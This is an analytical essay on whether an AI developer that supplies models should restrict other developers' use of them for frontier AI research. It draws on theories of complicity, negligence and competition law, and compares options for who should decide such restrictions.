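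The legal philosopher John Gardner draws a less sharp line between contributing to a wrong and failing to prevent it. *Complicity and Causality* (Gardner, 2007) treats preventing wrongdoing as everyone's concern and accepts that failing to prevent a wrong can sometimes make a person an accomplice. Gardner still thinks people should usually attend more to their own conduct, because they control it better and because intervening in other people's affairs tends to be more burdensome and less effective. A supplier can turn down a request far more easily than it can stop another company from training a model, so on Gardner's reasoning it also has more responsibility for the help its own model gives than for failing to stop that company.

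### What makes someone complicit

In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) observe that people can be involved in others' wrongdoing in many ways, some worse than others. In a later summary, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), they define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, and each is fully responsible for it. Someone who merely pardons a wrong that is already over may be less than complicit, because the pardon contributes nothing to it.

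Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, sets out Lepora and Goodin's minimum conditions for complicity. The contributing act must not be involuntary or accidental. The person must also have believed, or should reasonably have believed, that the other party was doing or planning something wrong and that the act would contribute to it. Someone who meets these conditions has a moral case to answer, though helping may still have been the right choice overall.

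Complicity also comes in degrees. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a guide to the book, gives their formula for blame:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

*Responsibility* depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily and knew about both the contribution and the wrong. *Badness* is how bad the main wrong is. *Contribution* includes *centrality* (how large and how essential the help was), how close the help was to the harm in the chain of causes, and whether the helper could have reversed the help. *Shared purpose* is how far the helper wanted what the wrongdoer wanted.

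Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1. A supplier with full knowledge (1) makes a small contribution (0.1) to a very bad wrong (0.8) whose purpose it doesn't share (0). Multiplying the first three numbers gives a blame of 0.08. If the supplier is only half aware, its blame falls to 0.04. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has no responsibility in this sense, so the teller's blame is zero however essential the help was. Nobody can measure these factors to a decimal place, but because they are multiplied, even a tiny contribution can leave a good deal of blame if the possible wrong is enormous. Lack of knowledge is then the main thing that excuses distant contributors such as the laboratory's electricity company.

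The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that a person can be accountable for a harm without having made a difference to it. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post about a talk he gave, describes his best-known example, the firebombing of Dresden in 1945. About 8,000 airmen flew in 1,000 planes, and just as many people would have died if 999 planes had flown, so each airman could truthfully say that he had changed nothing. Kutz still holds them accountable for what they did together because they took part intentionally, "independently of the actual difference I make".

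Katz explains that, for Kutz, people take part in a group's project only if they have overlapping ideas of a shared goal and each act to contribute to it. They don't have to want the goal, so an airman who hated the mission but flew for fear of dishonourable discharge still took part. Katz argues that a shopper who buys a dress doesn't join the retailer's project of making a profit. Similarly, a supplier that sells access to thousands of companies doesn't ordinarily join each one's project of building a model. Kutz's principle would apply to a supplier that sent its own engineers to work on a customer's training run. For ordinary sales, the case for responsibility has to rest on the supplier's contribution and knowledge.

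### The receiving developer's free choice

A defender of the supplier can object that the receiving developer freely chose to build a dangerous model and neglect its safeguards. The best-known version of this kind of objection is Bernard Williams's, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. In his example, an officer tells Jim, a visitor, that Pedro will shoot twenty captives unless Jim shoots one of them. Williams accepts that Jim may be responsible in some sense for the deaths if he refuses, but denies that Jim would be making Pedro shoot. Pedro has his own intentions, and Jim's refusal only leaves him an opportunity to carry them out.

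Williams's example does little to excuse the supplier, because Jim's refusal doesn't help Pedro. Jim would be much more like a supplier if he sold Pedro the ammunition. Every accomplice acts through somebody else's choice. If that choice removed the accomplice's responsibility, a getaway driver would be innocent because the robbers had freely decided to rob the bank. Gardner argues that accomplices make their difference through the people they help, so anyone deciding what to do has to consider what others will do as a result. The receiving developer remains fully responsible for its own decision, but that doesn't relieve the supplier of all responsibility.

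This reply is only as strong as the supplier's ability to foresee what its customers will do. Suppose that 1,000 customers use its model for large training runs and that one in 200 of them, on average, is reckless. The chance that at least one is reckless is over 99%, so the supplier can foresee that it will almost certainly help a reckless developer, even if it has no reason to suspect any particular customer.

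The difference is large when the harm is unlikely. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that a reckless developer's model has a 0.5% yearly chance of leading to catastrophe. A supplier that knows a customer is reckless then faces a yearly risk of 1 in 200. If it knows nothing about the customer, and 0.5% of customers are reckless, the risk is 1 in 40,000. Knowing that some customers will be reckless is therefore a good reason to find out more about customers, but not to treat each of them as a wrongdoer.

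A supplier can't avoid responsibility just by not checking on its customers. In Kutz's *Complicity* (2000), a gun dealer sells a shotgun without checking the buyer's police record, though he should have, and robbers use it in a raid in which a guard dies. Kutz uses the case to ask who belongs in the "they" of "they robbed the bank". The dealer clearly isn't part of the gang, but Lepora and Goodin's conditions can still apply to him, because perhaps he *should* have believed that his customer was planning a crime.

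A developer has a better excuse if it was deceived. Katz imagines a shopper who buys from a website that claims to sell fair-trade clothes but secretly gets them from an exploitative company. She doesn't seem complicit until she learns the truth and keeps buying. Anthropic was in a similar position when distillers opened fraudulent accounts. Once it had found about 24,000 of them, it knew about the fraud and had to take reasonable steps against it. If a distiller still got through despite those steps, the distiller would bear almost all the blame.

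### If someone else would help anyway

Premise 4 is doubtful if a refused developer can use another model, but it is less clear that the supplier's responsibility disappears too. In *Against Utilitarianism*, an abridged extract, Williams describes George, a chemist in poor health with small children and no job. An older colleague can get him work in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George declines, the job will go to someone likely to pursue the research with more zeal.

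Someone who judges actions only by their results would tell George to take the job. Williams doubts that this answer is obviously right, because the reasoning behind it leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. He connects this idea with integrity, the fit between a person's deepest commitments and their actions. A company has such commitments only in a loose sense, so this part of the argument applies poorly to companies.

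But a supplier usually has an easier choice than George. George's refusal would make matters worse, because a keener chemist would replace him. A developer that loses access to Fable normally switches to a somewhat weaker model, which leaves the world slightly safer or no different. The supplier would be in George's position only if its refusal strengthened a more careless competitor, for example by sending it much more revenue.

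A supplier has still contributed to a project when someone else could have provided the same help. If Claude writes training code that GPT-6 Astra could have written, the code is still Claude's work. Similarly, a hired killer is still guilty even if another one was available.

It is harder to say who contributed when several helpers act at once. Katz considers a motion that needs three votes and receives four. None of the four was necessary, since the other three would have been enough. But each was a necessary part of a group of three that was enough to pass the motion, so Katz concludes that all four voters contributed. He says the same of ten thousand strangers who all throw rocks at a man when ten rocks would have killed him. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* also argues, against Kutz, that such cases don't force us to stop requiring a causal connection.

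Derek Parfit reached the related conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. In his example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes the victim worse off, since the other would have killed him anyway, but together they kill him. Parfit counted only the acts of the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, so that adding an uninvolved person to the group does not make that person guilty.

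Applied to AI, this principle has more force the more a joint refusal would achieve. Suppose that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would each help a reckless developer, and that the developer would fail if all three refused. Each of them then does wrong by helping, even though refusing alone would achieve nothing. But if an open-weight model would serve the developer almost as well, a refusal by all three would change very little. In the earlier worked case, a refusal by every leading company delayed the developer by nearly three weeks in a year. Parfit's principle lets a supplier count that whole delay, not just its own part of it, as a reason to refuse.

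A supplier still has a reason to refuse to help with wrongdoing when its help would make little difference, though perhaps a weak one. Katz accepts that a shopper contributes very little to a giant retailer's wrongdoing, and doesn't think complicity makes buying from such companies wrong overall in most cases. A weak reason is enough when acting on it does little harm, and turning away a developer that the supplier knows to be reckless doesn't harm honest users. A filter that interrupts thousands of honest researchers needs a much better justification than keeping the supplier from contributing slightly to somebody's wrongdoing.

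### Four helpers of the same laboratory

Suppose a laboratory is recklessly building a dangerous model. Its engineers learned their trade from a textbook, a manufacturer sold it chips, a consultant advises it, and a general-purpose AI model answers its coding questions.

| Helper | What the helper knows | Size of the contribution | Shared purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook author | Nothing about the laboratory | Tiny | None |
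| Chip seller | The buyer and the size of the order | Large | None |
| Consultant | The project in detail | Moderate to large | Often some |
| Supplier of a model that answers one question | Almost nothing | Tiny | None |

A textbook author contributes to the harm that readers do with what they learn, but is hardly to blame for it. Similarly, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* concludes that a researcher who develops a better facial-recognition algorithm contributes to the harm that others later do with it, but may not be blameworthy. The textbook author would be more to blame if the book taught something useful for little besides causing a catastrophe.

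The chip seller is a harder case, because a training run needs chips. Its defence is that it sells ordinary goods to anyone at the market price. Hajdin (2024), in *Neutral Business Assistance and the Limits of Complicity Under International Criminal Law*, calls this "neutral business assistance", meaning routine and apparently legitimate business that contributes to a crime. The fact that a sale was routine may be evidence that the seller suspected nothing, but it does not excuse a seller who delivers 50,000 chips to a laboratory it knows to be reckless.

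This makes it hard to justify applying premise 5 only to AI suppliers. Chips often limit a developer more than code does, so a company that knowingly sells chips to a reckless laboratory may contribute more than one whose model debugs the laboratory's software. Both companies should have to justify their part, and the AI supplier isn't excused because the chip seller may have contributed more.

A consultant who knows the laboratory's plans and designs its training run may be a full participant rather than merely complicit. The guide, applying Lepora and Goodin's categories, counts consultants as full participants if they customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. Working only on a harmless part of the business wouldn't necessarily free the consultant from complicity. Katz thinks an agency that funds the arts through a government engaged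 in ethnic cleansing is complicit even if it earmarks the money, perhaps because the donation lends legitimacy to everything the government does.

But the consultant might be there to improve the laboratory's safeguards. Lepora and Goodin discuss a similar choice faced by humanitarian workers. Supplying a warlord may be the lesser evil if people would otherwise starve, though they insist it is still an evil. A supplier that cuts off a reckless laboratory could reasonably keep helping with its safety research, provided the work really was safety research and didn't make the dangerous model more useful.

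Any programmer might ask an AI model why a program runs out of memory, and answering is no more blameworthy than explaining it in a textbook. But a textbook author's work ends with publication, while the model keeps answering and its supplier can see the customer's account. If a laboratory asks 20,000 such questions about one training run over six months, the answers together may help it as much as a consultant's advice would, and the supplier could find out what they are for. The supplier's responsibility grows with the length and closeness of the relationship, so a filter that checks each request separately examines only single answers, where the case for holding the supplier responsible is weakest.

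### Four possible duties

"Restrict the help" could mean several quite different things, and they don't all need the same premises.

| Duty | What has to be true | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse customers known to be dangerous | The help contributes, and premise 2 is true of that customer | The dangerous customer |
| Check who customers are | Premise 2 is true of some customers, and checks can find them | All the customers it checks, usually slightly |
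| Restrict a category of help for everyone | Premises 1 to 4 | Honest developers and researchers, sometimes heavily |
| Apply the same limits to oneself | Premises 1, 3 and 4 are true of the supplier's own work | The supplier |

The easiest duty to defend is refusing a customer known to be dangerous. It needs only a modest version of premise 1, that the help really contributes, and doesn't require the supplier's model to be better than the alternatives. The supplier also doesn't have to show that refusing will lower the total risk, although a refusal that clearly raised it would be hard to justify. The difficulty is knowing which customers are dangerous, because a supplier that competes with its customers will be tempted to accept weak evidence that they are careless.

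The duty to check customers follows from the gun dealer's case. How much checking is reasonable depends on what the customer could do with the help. Investigating a student who trains a spam filter would be absurd, but it is much more reasonable to ask who is behind an account that has spent months on a training run across thousands of chips. The duty also depends on part of premise 4, because making customers prove who they are is pointless if a reckless developer can easily use a reseller.

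A supplier that restricts a whole category of help has to show that the harm this prevents justifies the loss to the people it turns away. Most of them have done nothing wrong, so the supplier can't say that serving them would make it complicit.

A supplier may be allowed to impose such a restriction without having a duty to do so. It doesn't owe every customer its best model for every task, any more than a publisher owes every author a contract. Honest researchers can fairly complain about the burden, and about deception if the supplier hides the restriction, without having a right to the service. Premise 5 is the stronger claim that the supplier ought to restrict the help. If premises 1 to 4 are only weakly supported, the restriction may be permissible but not required.

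Whether the supplier must apply the same limits to itself depends on its reason for limiting others. The revised system card for Fable 5 states that Anthropic is concerned about speeding up AI development overall. That concern applies at least as strongly to Anthropic's own research, where its models are probably more useful than they are to most customers. Anthropic would be speeding up development directly, so its responsibility would not depend on a theory of complicity.

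In its February report, Anthropic instead worried about developers that lack adequate safeguards. By that reasoning, it can consistently use Claude for its own research while refusing to help others, but only if its own safeguards are adequate. Jeremy Howard's complaint that Anthropic keeps using its best model for frontier research is therefore a strong objection to the reason in the system card but a weaker one to the reason in the February report.

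### Limits in biology and in AI publishing

Biologists have longer experience with *dual-use* research, which can be used for good or harm. In 1974 a group of American scientists called for a voluntary pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year, participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on precautions that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. In January 2012 scientists studying how the H5N1 bird flu virus might spread between mammals paused their work for what they expected to be 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

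These limits covered a whole category of work, but they also applied to the scientists who proposed them, and they led to a review. Anthropic's restriction applies to its customers but not its own staff, and it has no stated end. The limits in biology are therefore a better precedent for restrictions that a supplier also follows than for restrictions it places only on outsiders.

An experiment to make a flu virus more transmissible is also much easier to recognise than code for training a frontier model. Even so, restraint in biology didn't stop the Soviet Union, which secretly ran a large biological weapons programme for about two decades after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons.

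AI researchers have traditionally shared their papers, code and data freely. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, argue that indiscriminate sharing favours the least careful groups. Even if 90% of the groups trying to build very advanced AI are careful, the other 10% may be the most likely to build and deploy powerful models. They note that Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published its work on AI capabilities, to avoid speeding up progress. The company had therefore limited itself for much the same reason it later gave for limiting customers, though keeping research secret also has commercial advantages.

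*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) concludes that some highly capable models will be too risky to release openly, at least at first, partly because a developer can't take back published weights. It suggests staged release, in which a developer gradually makes a model more widely available, and structured access, which gives researchers and auditors the kinds of access their work requires.

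This case for caution is weaker for providing a model's answers than for releasing its weights. A supplier can't recover code its model has already written, but it can stop helping a customer later if new evidence appears. It can also choose which customers to help, whereas an author who puts a paper online can withhold a topic but can't choose who reads the paper. Structured access is therefore a closer guide for suppliers than a ban on publishing.

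Wasil and colleagues recommend that each company have a review board for publications and model releases, with safety and security staff among its members, and that researchers complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before each decision. A similar board could decide which outside AI researchers to exempt from a filter on frontier development. Applicants could describe their project, the chips available to them and any plans to publish the model's weights.

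## Self-interest, concentrated power and who should decide

A review board inside a supplying developer would be judging its company's competitors. Even a board of safety staff would know that each refusal also protected its employer's lead. Premise 5 has the same problem, because it gives the duty to restrict help to the company that gains most from restricting it.

Critics of the June restriction on Fable 5 made versions of this complaint. Jeremy Howard argued that if only Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research, the frontier would still advance and the "power imbalance" would grow. Dean Ball worried about AI safety looking like a cover for monopoly, and Behnam Neyshabur worried about capabilities becoming concentrated. Goldman, who reported these reactions, also notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the release.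 The filing gave the company another reason to protect its lead.

Nathan Lambert gave Anthropic more credit, accepting in Interconnects that its visible filters for hacking and biology were consistent, if frustrating. He asked why AI research didn't get a visible filter too, and called the measures as a whole a mix of reasonable safety policies and "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics". When Anthropic made the AI research filter visible, he praised the quick change but said it did not fully restore trust.

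Anthropic's defenders can reply that a rule may serve both profit and safety. An airline that grounds a faulty plane protects its passengers and its reputation, and the benefit to its reputation doesn't make the decision wrong. If restricting Fable delays a dangerous model, people are safer whatever Anthropic's motive was.

But motive matters more when outsiders can't check the benefit. Anthropic decides how dangerous the help is, which requests count and when the restriction ends. A company that profits from a rule may settle doubtful cases in favour of keeping it. Companies can also overestimate danger. Singh recalls in an essay for the competition-policy site ProMarket that OpenAI at first held back GPT-2 as possibly too dangerous, and that the large-scale harms people anticipated did not follow its release.

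### Tests that could tell the motives apart

A restriction that exists for safety should have some features that a purely commercial one would lack. The table applies five tests to the Fable 5 restriction.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the rule bind the company's own work? | No. Anthropic uses Claude for its own frontier research |
| Does it exempt careful rivals? | Anthropic has announced no exemption for AI developers |
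| Does it follow a published risk threshold? | No. Anthropic acted before its models met its threshold for automated research |
| Can a flagged customer appeal? | Customers learn that the filter flagged them, but Anthropic has announced no appeal process |
| Do outsiders review it? | Nobody has published a review of the filter |

The fourth result has improved since June. Willison reported that Anthropic's programming interface now returns a reason for each refusal, which a customer needs in order to contest it. The last result could improve too, because in September Anthropic promised outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators could examine the filter's error rates and internal discussions of why the company introduced it.

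Failing one of these tests is weaker evidence than passing it. Suppose a reader thinks safety and profit are equally likely to be the main motive for a restriction. Judging a rival's safeguards is hard, so perhaps only 40% of safety-minded companies would exempt careful rivals, compared with 5% of profit-minded ones. If a company does exempt them, the probability that safety was its main motive rises from 50% to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or 89%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.95), or 39%.

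Three independent failures with the same odds would bring the probability down to about 20%. But the failures probably aren't independent, since a company in a hurry to release a model might skip an exemption, a threshold and an outside review for the same reason. The results justify suspicion of Anthropic, but they don't show that it acted in bad faith.

Anthropic's support for regulation could be evidence against the charge of self-interest. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes that governments require outside evaluation of the most capable models, with civil penalties that rise with a company's revenue. Developers would have to assess several risks, including automated research. Such rules would bind Anthropic, but large companies can use regulation to keep small ones out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accused AI companies of "moat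 digging", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

The details of Anthropic's proposal count somewhat against that reading. It would cover only developers that build models with more than 10²⁵ training operations *and* either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the largest Olmo 3 run took

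6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about an eighth of the threshold. Most small competitors would escape the rules, but the careless developers described in premise 2 might escape them too. A company that saved money by distilling someone else's model might train something dangerous while staying below both financial limits.

### Power for the supplier and for its rivals

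A supplier that keeps the best research tool for itself can improve its models faster than its customers can, then use the improved models to pull further ahead. The size of this lead depends on how good the next best tool is. In the earlier worked case, twelve months' unaided work took 8.7 months with the withheld model and 8.9 months with the substitute. Each year, the supplier would gain the equivalent of about two weeks' unaided work on a rival using the substitute. If the withheld model instead doubled the supplier's unaided pace, the gain on that rival would be nearly eight months' work.

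The Fable 5 restriction alone therefore probably adds little to Anthropic's power. A company that kept a much stronger model for its own use could gain far more power, whether it held the model back for safety or for profit. Forethought considers automated AI research the main way a small lead could become a decisive advantage.

A supplier also gains power by choosing who gets access. In April Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to a consortium of more than 40 companies, called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Singh points out that Google, which could use the model to secure its browser, and the security company CrowdStrike got access while their smaller competitors did not. There were good reasons to tell defenders about dangerous flaws before attackers could find them, but the arrangement also let Anthropic influence which companies became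 safer first.

A supplier that helps another developer gives it power, which it may use worse than the supplier would. The earlier formula for decisive power multiplies the change in a developer's chance of a decisive lead by the chance that the lead becomes lasting power (30%) and the chance that the developer abuses that power. Suppose that restricting help lowers a rival's chance of a decisive lead by one percentage point and raises the supplier's by the same amount. If the rival has a 50% chance of abusing lasting power and the supplier has a 10% chance, the restriction removes 0.15 percentage points of risk and adds 0.03, a net reduction of 0.12. If both are equally likely to abuse it, the restriction leaves this risk unchanged.

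The case for restricting help on these grounds depends on the supplier being more trustworthy than its rivals, which the supplier judges for itself. Restrictions are easier to defend when the recipient is a state that already represses its citizens than when it is another American company or a university. Most developers receiving help also have little chance of gaining a decisive lead, so careless release is usually the greater concern.

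Publishing a model's weights spreads power more widely, because the company gives up exclusive control of the model, but it also lets anyone remove the safeguards. Someone who mainly fears concentrated power may therefore want suppliers to help companies that release open-weight models, while someone who mainly fears biological weapons may want them to refuse.

### Negligence and harm done by others

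If a receiving developer's model caused a disaster, victims might sue the supplier for *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care. No American court appears to have decided whether a supplier owes that care when its model helps build another.

A supplier could not defend itself just by showing that its competitors were equally careless. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat at fault for lacking a working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one. The court compared the cost of a radio with the value of the cargo that the owners lost. Judge Learned Hand, who decided the case, later expressed the idea as a formula. A defendant is negligent if

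*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. A precaution that works only some of the time prevents only part of *P* × *L*.

Suppose a supplier takes on a customer with a 1 in 200 chance of being reckless. In the earlier illustration, a week of help to a reckless developer added about 740 expected deaths, or 15 if the yearly risk was much lower. Helping this customer for a week would therefore add 3.7 or 0.075 expected deaths. If an identity check prevents the harm one time in ten and each life is valued at $10 million, the check is worth $3.7 million on the higher estimate and $75,000 on the lower. A $1,000 check would easily be reasonable in both cases. A broad filter is much harder to justify this way, because it also makes honest researchers lose work.

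The victims would also have to prove causation, which normally means showing that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. If the receiving developer could have used another model and finished a week later, the supplier's lawyers would argue that the supplier's help did not legally cause the harm. Courts sometimes relax this rule when each of several causes was enough alone. The receiving developer's own wrongdoing might also relieve the supplier of liability, though courts can still hold a defendant liable for another person's wrong that it should have foreseen and guarded against.

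Kierans and colleagues propose following nuclear law, under which operators remain liable for harm done by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate. This is a good precedent for stolen model weights. It fits engineering help less well, because customers, unlike thieves, have the supplier's permission to use the service, and the service has many harmless uses.

Even strict liability rules would have a limited effect on catastrophic risk. At $10 million a life, a disaster that killed ten million people would cause $100 trillion of damage. No company could pay this, so the threat of a lawsuit can't make a company take the full harm into account. American law caps nuclear operators' liability, but as Kierans and colleagues note, the cap doesn't limit the damage an accident can do.

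### Refusing customers alone or together

American competition law usually lets a company choose its customers. The main exception is for companies with monopoly power. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a company that owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains and had ended a long-running joint ticket with the fourth. The court later said this case was near the outer limit of what the law forbids.

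A rival could argue that Anthropic similarly cut back help it was already selling. But Anthropic's terms had always been unfavourable to competing developers, and the rival would also have to prove that Anthropic has monopoly power even though OpenAI and Google sell models of broadly similar ability. The law may become stricter in some places. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a new California ban on monopolisation takes effect next year and that the European Commission has adopted guidance on dominant companies excluding others.

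Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a company that decides alone to pause raises little legal concern, but a formal agreement between rivals raises much more. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. They condemn some kinds *per se*, without considering any justification, and an agreement to limit output can be one of these. The features that make a pause agreement work, such as verification and penalties, also help to prove that an agreement exists.

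Felstead analyses pauses in companies' own development, but suppliers that agreed to refuse the same customers would face a similar problem. Singh warns that courts could treat a joint refusal to deal as illegal per se. A safety justification might not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that price competition among engineers would endanger the public, reasoning that the law is based on the assumption that competition is good.

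Legal risk gives suppliers a reason to choose a less effective rule. A company that acts alone in refusing to supply a developer is fairly safe legally, but a joint refusal, which would delay the developer for longer, could bring years of litigation and triple damages.

Even public support for slowing down has led to a lawsuit. In September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact to slow AI development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The subscribers say the pact formed largely on 12 September, when the heads of the other companies publicly endorsed Amodei's proposal. The court must decide whether those endorsements amount to an agreement. The suit concerns the companies' own progress and does not challenge limits on the help they sell.

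In July, members of Congress from both parties proposed a limited exception. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors had advised on the bill, explains that the bill would protect companies that share information or coordinate delays to address listed security risks. These risks include distillation by companies in China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, and AI that improves itself in dangerous ways. Companies would have to notify the Department of Justice before a coordinated delay, and would have to prove in court that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing those risks.

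That condition would be hard to meet for a rule that also protects profits. Arguing that a restriction can have two motives may be a good moral defence, but it would be a poor legal one under this bill. It's unclear whether a lasting refusal to help other developers with engineering would count as a delay in developing or releasing AI.

Ferguson has said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption, while OpenAI says it can work with its rivals on safety without one. Most of the competition experts that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) consulted opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help. One warned that industries had a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. (The Chamber is a business lobby, but the contributors disagreed among themselves.)

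### Export controls and AI safety laws

Governments can also restrict access directly. Just Security reports that the US government placed export controls on Mythos and Fable for 18 days. Export controls generally depend on where a product goes and who receives it, so they can keep a model from a Chinese company however careful it is, but they don't normally stop a careless American company from using an American model at home. If Kratsios is right that Moonshot distilled Fable, legal limits on access didn't prevent it.

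California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Tam explains in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. None of the duties Tam describes requires a supplier to refuse help to another developer.

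SB 53, the California law on which Anthropic based its proposed definition of catastrophic risk, could still be relevant. It covers a foreseeable risk that developing, using or deploying a model will "materially contribute" to significant death, injury or damage. A model that wrote much of a dangerous rival's training code might fit that wording. But a duty to publish and report would only make the supplier explain how it handled the risk, and the supplier could keep selling the help.

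The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. The EU's code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply, focuses on risks from a provider's own models. It appears to contain no express duty to withhold help from other developers, so a supplier that restricts such help is mostly setting its own policy.

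### Who should decide

Letting each company decide has practical advantages. The supplier sees the requests, can act the same day, and doesn't need its competitors to agree. But it is judging its rivals, and the people it turns away can't vote it out. In its framework, Anthropic suggests that a government agency should have to apply its rules consistently to all developers and that a developer should be able to challenge penalties quickly in court, but Anthropic's own customers have neither protection when its filter blocks them.

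An industry agreement would close off more alternatives, so it could delay a reckless developer for longer. It would also let the largest suppliers decide together which smaller companies may catch up. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have raised similar fears about letting the leading developers coordinate on safety. The people most affected would have no say in such an agreement by default.

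A government has a better claim to make rules for everyone, including the supplier. If Congress required suppliers to restrict certain help, they could comply without conspiring against their customers. One bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The secretary could then act directly against a reckless developer receiving such help, which might be better than asking every supplier to guess who is reckless.

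But governments are slow and have an interest in power. A government that controlled access to the best research models might favour its political allies or its armed forces. In the United States, the constitution also limits what the government can do. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think courts would probably allow Congress to create a licensing system for releasing models. They expect a law that classified AI research as secret to be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They also think the constitutional right to free speech probably protects text that people produce with language models. A government ban on help with training code could therefore face a free-speech challenge that a company's own filter would not, because the right restrains only governments.

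National laws also apply only within a country's borders. Forethought suggests an international project with a monopoly on very large training runs aimed at automating AI research or chip design, leaving companies free to build other kinds of AI. Forethought thinks this could be enforced because so few companies can afford such runs, and inspectors could work inside those companies. But it is hard to distinguish a model that is good at programming from one that can automate AI research. The project would also concentrate the ability that Forethought considers most dangerous, so it would be safer only if several countries could really control it.

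An independent body could avoid some of these problems. A developer seeking help would show the body its security, safety tests and any plans to publish weights, without revealing them to a competitor. The body would certify developers with adequate safeguards, and each supplier would decide separately whether to help the certified ones. Felstead thinks a similar arrangement for pauses, in which each company contracts separately with a shared auditor, would be easier to defend than a direct agreement but would still carry legal risk.

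The body would need money and qualified staff, and Anthropic says a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't yet exist. Developers might also look for the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggests that governments could rate evaluators and assign good ones at random, paid from a common fund. A reckless developer could still ignore the body and use an open-weight model, but a careful one would have a way to get help that the present filter blocks.

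Without waiting for a new law, Anthropic could ask outside evaluators to decide which AI researchers and developers its filter should exempt, let rejected applicants appeal to someone who doesn't work for Anthropic, and publish how often the evaluators disagreed with the company. Accepting decisions that favour its competitors would give outsiders much better evidence of its motives than another statement about safety.
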